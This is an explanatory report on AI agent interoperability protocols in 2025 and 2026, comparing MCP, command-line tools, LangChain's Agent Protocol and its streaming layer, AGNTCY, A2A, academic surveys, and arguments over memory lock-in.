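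On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (2025), part of the Linux Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects. This gave competitors less reason to fear that Anthropic would change the standard to suit itself. Anthropic founded the Agentic AI Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and its leading members also include Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI was now helping to fund the foundation that housed MCP, the successor to its own Plugins, which had been one of the failed precedents in the debate.

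### The case for the command line

By early 2026, some developers had decided that coding agents did not need MCP. Eric Holmes summed up this view in the title of a post, *MCP is dead. Long live the CLI*. A CLI, or command-line interface, is a program that people control by typing commands in a terminal. Coding agents can use a terminal too, and models have already learned many common commands.

The strongest argument is that MCP tools fill up the model's context, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. In August 2025, Willison reported Geoffrey Huntley's estimate that GitHub's MCP server added 93 tools and used 55,000 tokens before the agent had done anything. That was almost a third of the roughly 176,000 tokens available in a typical coding tool. GitHub's own command, `gh`, offered similar features while using almost no tokens. Commands can also pass data straight to one another,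 whereas MCP results usually go through the model, which uses more tokens and gives it another chance to make mistakes. Willison had stopped using MCP with coding agents by late 2025.

Tool descriptions and intermediate results take up an agent's context partly because of how applications use MCP. In November 2025, Anthropic proposed presenting MCP tools to an agent as files of code. The agent would open only the files it needed and write a short program to pass data between tools. This would keep most descriptions and intermediate results out of the context, but it requires an agent that can run code.

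chrlschn (2026), in *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!*, accepted that commands can save tokens but pointed out that this advantage shrinks with a company's own commands. Models have not seen them in training, so the agent has to read instructions for them as well, without MCP's consistent structure. chrlschn also argued that critics often had local servers in mind, while servers shared across an organisation are a very different case. A shared server can supply approved prompts and documents to every team, which is a better argument for keeping prompts in MCP than any Chase offered in 2025.

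The other main defence of MCP is authorisation. A command that runs in the agent's terminal often needs a password or key that the agent could read. With MCP, the surrounding application can hold the key and make the request itself. Willison (2026) quoted Sean Lynch's suggestion in June that the ideal MCP might be only a gateway for authorisation. In September, Willison agreed that a coding agent with full internet access had almost no reason to use MCP. But he thought MCP made it much easier to build more restricted agents, with control over which services they can reach, a simple way for users to connect accounts, and a record of what the agent did. By then the stateless revision of MCP had revived his interest, and he had written an MCP plugin for his database software.

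The command-line objection is convincing for a programmer who trusts an agent with a terminal, but much less so for a company that gives thousands of employees access to its billing system, or for a ChatGPT user who has no terminal for an agent to use.

### MCP in agents that developers write

Chase had ruled out MCP for agents he wrote himself, but LangChain now builds its products expecting many developers to use it in theirs. Runkle called MCP the most popular way to connect agents to tools, and in the September example, a developer writes an agent that connects to their own company's billing and documentation servers. No published figure separates these developers from people adding tools to ChatGPT or Cursor, so it is unclear how many developers use MCP this way.

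The debate largely missed a good reason to use MCP. Chase and Campos asked who controls the agent, but it also matters who controls the tool. If a billing team runs an MCP server, developers elsewhere in the company can use it without writing and maintaining their own connection. For a small function that only one agent needs, MCP still adds work for little benefit. In the documentation for its older adapters, LangChain suggests that developers who plan to run a local MCP server inside a web service first ask whether an ordinary tool would do.

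By August 2026, Chase was describing MCP as one of the standards for driving agent harnesses, the ready-made software around a model that runs its loop and manages its tools. He listed MCP for connecting to other systems, `AGENTS.md` files for an agent's basic instructions, and skills for further guidance when the agent needs it. The list appeared in a post introducing Managed Deep Agents, a service in which LangChain supplies the harness and runs it for the customer.

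This is less of a reversal than it appears. A developer who uses a managed harness no longer writes the whole agent, so they are closer to the Cursor user in Chase's original argument. The service also accepts custom tools written as code, so developers can still tailor the agent and its tools to each other, which Campos thought production agents needed.

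## The Agent Protocol among competing standards, 2025 to 2026

On 6 March 2025, two days before LangChain published its debate about MCP, it joined Cisco and Galileo, a company that evaluates AI systems, in announcing AGNTCY. This open-source group wanted to give agents a common interface and build an "Internet of Agents". VentureBeat reported that the three companies were its core maintainers, with Glean and LlamaIndex as contributors. LangChain had published its own Agent Protocol, also meant to connect agents, less than four months earlier. Harrison Chase told VentureBeat that companies now knew how to build agents, and that a standard protocol would help with the next step, connecting them.

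### AGNTCY and the Agent Connect Protocol

Outshift, the Cisco unit behind the AGNTCY group, released code for describing agents, finding them in a directory and passing messages between them. It also released the Agent Connect Protocol, an interface for calling an agent over the web.

AGNTCY's *Agent Connect Protocol* closely resembles LangChain's Agent Protocol. In both, a client starts a run with `POST /runs`, gets back an identifier and the status `pending`, and collects the output from `/runs/{run_id}/wait`. Both also use `POST /threads` to create a thread and `POST /agents/search` to list the agents on a server.

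The two differ more in how they describe agents. LangChain's protocol provides schemas for an agent's input, output, state and configuration. AGNTCY also describes the questions an agent may stop to ask. Its sample email agent declares an interruption called `mail_send_approval`, which contains a draft's subject, body and recipients, and the format of the expected answer. A client can use this to build an approval screen before running the agent. AGNTCY also has each agent declare how callers should authenticate, which LangChain left out, but AGNTCY's requirements include nothing like LangChain's store for long-term memory.

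AGNTCY probably borrowed from LangChain, whose protocol came first and whose staff helped run the group, but neither project's front page confirms this. The acknowledgements in AGNTCY's *Agent Connect Protocol Specification* mention only the support of the Internet of Agents community, and LangChain's README does not mention AGNTCY.

The Agent Connect Protocol attracted little interest. Its repository had 150 stars and nine forks in September 2025, according to AGNTCY's GitHub page, and still had no published release in November. AGNTCY had joined the Linux Foundation on 29 July 2025, and its formative members there were Cisco, Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat, but not LangChain (Linux Foundation, 2025).

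By then, AGNTCY was building services around other protocols. In TechTarget's *Big vendors back Linux Foundation agentic workflows project*, a Cisco spokesperson said that AGNTCY made MCP servers and A2A agents easier to find and monitor. A2A, or Agent2Agent, is the protocol Google introduced in 2025 for agents to exchange tasks and messages. Outshift by Cisco reported that AGNTCY had nearly 150 members in 2026. Outshift's history of the project lists LangChain as a core maintainer at the launch, but mentions no later role for it and omits the Agent Connect Protocol.

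### A2A in LangChain's server

MCP can connect two agents if one treats the other as a tool. Outshift by Cisco thought this was enough when the second agent only supplies information, but recommended a protocol designed for agents when the two have to work together. LangChain used A2A for this purpose in its products.

Suppose a courier company's agent needs to ask the shop's support agent about a damaged parcel. LangChain's Agent Server gives the support agent an A2A address, and the exchange goes like this:

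1. The courier's agent fetches the support agent's agent card, a file with its name, description, skills, accepted formats and address.
2. It sends a message. The server starts a run and creates a task, with a `taskId` for this request and a `contextId` for the conversation. By default, the server holds the request open until the run finishes. The courier's agent can instead ask for the task immediately and check on it later.
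3. To ask a follow-up question, it sends the `contextId` without the old `taskId`. The server creates a new task in the same conversation.
4. If the support agent needs approval for a refund, the task's state changes to "input required". The courier's agent replies with both identifiers, and the task continues.

The server uses the `contextId` directly as the LangGraph `thread_id`, so an A2A conversation is an ordinary LangGraph thread. The identifier must therefore be in LangGraph's format, and a caller that makes up one such as `session-42` gets an error.

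Agents using the Agent Protocol can expect the same question in different fields. A2A avoids this problem by having callers send text or files in standard messages. A LangGraph agent must have a `messages` field in its state to accept them. The server rejects A2A calls to agents without that field, including agents that take only a structured form.

LangChain's support for A2A is incomplete. Agent Server implements only JSON-RPC, one of the three ways A2A allows requests to be encoded. It accepts four methods from A2A's older version 0.3, but not the one for rejoining a task's stream. By default it also returns messages from the entire conversation with each task, so a client that doesn't filter them may display old tool results again. LangChain runs A2A's official compatibility tests on every build and compares the results with a list of known failures.

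When a user asked on LangChain's forum for *Native Support for A2A Protocol*, an employee pointed to the A2A support in the company's commercial Agent Server but called the protocol "over-engineered and under-specified". The user asked what that meant, and also wanted an easy way for a LangGraph node to delegate work to a remote agent. Agent Server's A2A support makes LangChain agents available to others, but it does not give the open-source framework a simple way to call agents elsewhere.

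IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, another competitor, merged into A2A in 2025. The project's repository, i-am-bee's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)*, became read-only on 27 August and now directs users to a migration guide.

### The streaming layer of 2026

While A2A was absorbing a rival, LangChain was extending the Agent Protocol. In spring 2026 it added a streaming layer that can replay output a client missed while disconnected. The layer also gives clients a standard way to follow one agent inside a larger system, which the 2024 version lacked.

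The design was still changing in April. Socket's *@langchain/protocol*, a comparison of two early versions of the package, shows that LangChain first modelled the layer on WebDriver BiDi, a standard for controlling web browsers. LangChain then switched to a simpler design based on threads, removing 528 lines of the file and adding 109. LangChain (2026) still labelled its Python type definitions alpha software on 1 May.

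In LangChain's *Agent Streaming Protocol*, the client sends commands, such as `run.start`, and the server sends events. Each event belongs to a channel. The `messages` channel carries the model's output, `tools` carries events about tool calls, and `lifecycle` carries events for when an agent starts, finishes, fails or pauses. Each event also has a namespace, a path showing which agent it came from. The path is empty for the main agent and `["researcher"]` for a child agent of that name.

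Suppose the shop's support agent has a researcher that investigates missing parcels, and a member of staff wants to watch the researcher without seeing everything else. The staff member's dashboard opens a stream:

```
POST /threads/229c1834-.../stream
{"channels": ["messages", "tools",
              "lifecycle", "input"],
 "namespaces": [["researcher"]]}
```

It then starts the main agent by sending `run.start` to `/threads/229c1834-.../commands`. When the main agent hands work to the researcher, the dashboard receives events like this one, shortened here:

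```
{"type": "event", "seq": 43, "method": "tools",
 "params": {"namespace": ["researcher"],
            "data": {...}}}
```

The `seq` field is a sequence number that increases with each event. If the connection drops after event 43, the agent keeps working. The dashboard reopens the stream with the same channels and namespace, and adds `"since": 43`. The server sends the matching events after event 43, then continues with new ones as they happen.

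Recovery depends on the server having kept those events. LangChain lets servers store recent events in a buffer but does not require it, and the buffer may no longer contain older events. In that case, the server should tell the client that it missed events. The client can then request the thread's current state, which shows where the agent has got to but not every step it took.

The researcher may also need the staff member to make a decision, such as whether to open a claim with the courier. The server sends an `input.requested` event with the question and an `interruptId`. The dashboard shows the question to the staff member and returns the answer in an `input.respond` command with the same namespace and `interruptId`. The 2024 README listed "interrupted" as a possible thread status but did not specify this exchange.

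In the new layer, if a user sends a second message while a run is active, `run.start` passes it to the running agent instead of starting another run. The specification now defines this one behaviour, but a client still cannot choose between the four strategies that LangChain's commercial server offers.

The specification and LangChain's own product still differ. The specification puts the event stream at `/threads/{thread_id}/stream`, whereas LangChain's *Protocol v2 Command*, the reference page for Agent Server, puts it at `/threads/{thread_id}/stream/events`. A client written only from the specification would send its first request to the wrong endpoint.

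### From agent communication to user interfaces

By 2026, there were several ways to do much the same things with an agent:

| Protocol | What the caller starts | How the caller continues a conversation | How the agent asks for input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Protocol | A run | `thread_id` | An `input.requested` event |
| Agent Connect Protocol | A run | `thread_id` | A run output of type `interrupt` |
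| A2A | A task | `contextId` | A task state of "input required" |
| MCP (July 2026) | A tool call | An identifier from the tool, if it provides one | A result marked `input_required` |

The protocols overlapped so much that LangChain had to explain why its server needed more than one. *Deep Agents Deploy* (Runkle, 2026), a 9 April post introducing a command that puts an agent into production, described a different use for each. MCP let customers call their agents as tools, A2A was for systems of several agents, and the Agent Protocol was for building user interfaces.

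Gola introduced the Agent Protocol in 2024 as "a standard interface for agent communication". Seventeen months later, LangChain was recommending Google's protocol for that purpose. The streaming layer fits the Agent Protocol's new role well, because a person watching an agent wants to see text appear and tools run, while another agent may need only the result.

The change was not complete, however. By June 2026, the README for the protocol that Gola had announced also linked to two example servers, in Python and TypeScript, for subagents that a main agent starts in the background. The main agent and its subagents communicate through the Agent Protocol. LangChain can control both ends of this connection, so it has less need for A2A's agent cards or a standard that other companies accept.

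Even in its narrower role, the Agent Protocol is one of several options, including other standards for user interfaces. In TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)*, part of the documentation for a set of web development libraries, thread and run identifiers come from AG-UI, another protocol for connecting agents to interfaces. LangChain itself uses a different standard for code editors, described in its *Agent Client Protocol (ACP)*.

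### How neutral is the Agent Protocol?

LangChain has always presented the Agent Protocol as independent of any framework, and the basic interface of runs, threads and the store largely supports this.

The streaming layer is closer to LangGraph. Its `tasks` channel carries "Pregel tasks", the units of work in LangGraph's runtime, Pregel. Checkpoint events include the number of the "superstep", a round in which LangGraph runs one or more nodes before moving on. When a child agent starts, the event can give the cause as an "edge" between two parts of a graph. An agent written as a simple loop has no obvious equivalent for any of these. In LangChain's code, the channels are those LangGraph's runtime already produced, plus additions such as `lifecycle` and `input`.

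Other frameworks can still use much of the design. LangChain's specification allows extra fields in most records, lets applications define their own channels, and has clients ignore fields they do not recognise. A chat screen that subscribes only to `messages` and `tools` does not need information about supersteps, so a server for another framework could support it without imitating a graph.

This flexibility proved limited when LangChain later introduced a new type of event for tool-call arguments in version 1.7.0 of its core library. Agent Server passes events through unchanged, so the library version on the server determines which events clients receive. LangChain told developers to upgrade their clients first, because an older version of its own React package could stop updating the messages on screen. Outside developers therefore have to follow LangChain's library releases as well as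 the protocol.

LangChain's claim that Agent Server is framework-agnostic also needs qualifying, because LangGraph still runs the agents that customers bring from other frameworks. LangChain's documentation lists Google's Agent Development Kit, the Claude Agent SDK, Strands, CrewAI and AutoGen among the frameworks the server can host. But a developer deploys a Google agent by wrapping it as a LangGraph graph, much as the 2024 guides recommended for AutoGen and CrewAI.

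Servers from a range of other companies would be the best test of the protocol's neutrality, but few exist. In June 2026, every implementation listed in the README was LangChain's own. Glean's partial implementation is the clearest example from an established company. *Agent Protocol Server* (ibbybuilds, 2025), an independent open-source server, was advertised as a replacement for LangGraph Platform. It did not depend on LangChain's hosting business, but it was built on LangGraph and so still relied on LangChain's framework.

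The repository that Gola announced had 409 GitHub stars around July 2025, which suggests modest interest. That figure is too old to show the level of interest in late 2026, and stars do not measure use. A company can implement the interface privately, or get it automatically with LangChain's server, without anyone outside knowing.

### Surveys and the governance study

Researchers comparing agent protocols often leave out LangChain's. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) covered MCP, A2A, IBM's protocol and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which connects agents through decentralised identities. It advised organisations to adopt MCP first and IBM's protocol second. Within about three months, IBM's project had shut down its repository. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) also omitted LangChain's protocol, comparing MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora.

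*A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang et al., 2025) covered 14 protocols. According to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey et al., 2026), the survey sorted them by whether they connect an agent to outside data and tools or to other agents, and by whether they are general-purpose or built for one field. Gola's description would put the Agent Protocol with those that connect agents to each other. The job Runkle gave it, connecting an agent to a person's screen, fits neither the data-and-tools category nor the agent-to-agent one.

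Sander and colleagues found two categories too few and proposed five. They classified nine protocols by what an agent communicates with, what the messages contain, whether the protocol keeps a session's state, how agents find each other, and how flexible the message formats are. They expected short-term pressure towards protocols that handle both tools and other agents. In the long term, they thought several protocols would work together in layers, because no single design is likely to be the most versatile, most efficient and easiest to adopt. LangChain's server, which exposes the same agent through three protocols, is a small example of that arrangement.

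Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether protocols can support agents that decide as a group. In their example, five agents decide whether a proposed computer system meets compliance rules. One agent challenges a claim because there is no evidence of encryption, and the others vote. Kang and Diponegoro looked for six features: group membership, structured debate, voting, a record of minority views, rules for referring a decision to a person, and a tamper-evident log.

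One comparison covered MCP, A2A, IBM's protocol, ANP and ERC-8004, a proposal for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. It gave two points for each fully supported feature, up to a maximum of twelve, and no protocol scored more than two. None had voting, a record of dissent or rules for referring decisions to people. MCP's elicitation feature did not count as such a rule, because tools use it to request information and the protocol does not define when a person must take over.

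Kang and Diponegoro did not examine the Agent Protocol, but it would probably do no better by their standards. An `input.requested` event lets an agent ask a person for a decision, but the developer chooses when that happens. A thread's history might partly qualify as a log, although clients can delete threads and the specification does not make the record tamper-evident.

A low score is not necessarily a fault, since most of these protocols were designed for finding agents, calling them or exchanging data. Kang and Diponegoro counted only features written into each specification, and acknowledged that any of the protocols could carry votes as ordinary messages. The lack of built-in voting matters if agents from different companies have to vote together, because they would need to agree on a format for votes, whereas a company that runs all five agents can define its own.

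### Open interfaces and the ownership of memory

LangChain's strongest case for open interfaces in 2026 was about memory. Chase (2026) argued in *Your harness, your memory* that memory cannot be separated from the harness, because the harness decides what the model sees, saves and forgets. Companies can change models fairly easily when the model provider stores nothing for them, but once the provider keeps an agent's memory, changing provider may mean starting again without it.

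Chase described three levels of lock-in. In the mildest, a provider stores the conversation on its own servers, so a customer cannot continue it with another company's model. A closed harness is worse, because it may leave files on the customer's computer that no other harness can use. The worst is a service that keeps the entire harness and its long-term memory behind an API. Chase's example was Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic had just launched.

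To show how much memory matters, Chase described an email assistant that had learned his preferences over several months. Someone accidentally deleted it, and a new assistant made from the same template was much worse. The story shows that memory is valuable, but not that open systems protect it, since the assistant ran on LangChain's own product, Fleet, and had no backup.

LangChain had a commercial interest in this argument. Runkle's post, published two days earlier, presented LangChain's deployment service as the open alternative to Anthropic's, and Chase's post ended by recommending the company's Deep Agents harness. The harness is open source and works with many models, and customers can keep its memory in their own databases. But customers need a LangSmith licence from LangChain to run Agent Server on their own machines. Gaurav Ramesh, replying on a personal blog, called LangChain's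 set of products an "emergent moat". He argued that a customer could switch models but would still depend on one company for the framework, the runtime and the way the agent stores its memory.

The Agent Protocol solves part of this problem. Its store and thread endpoints give customers a documented way to read what an agent has saved, which a closed service might not offer. The endpoints do not define what a memory means or when an agent should use it, so another harness may be unable to interpret the same data. The interface helps most when a customer changes hosts. With the independent server from ibbybuilds, a customer can leave LangChain's hosting and keep a LangGraph agent, but moving that agent and its memory to a different framework still requires custom work.
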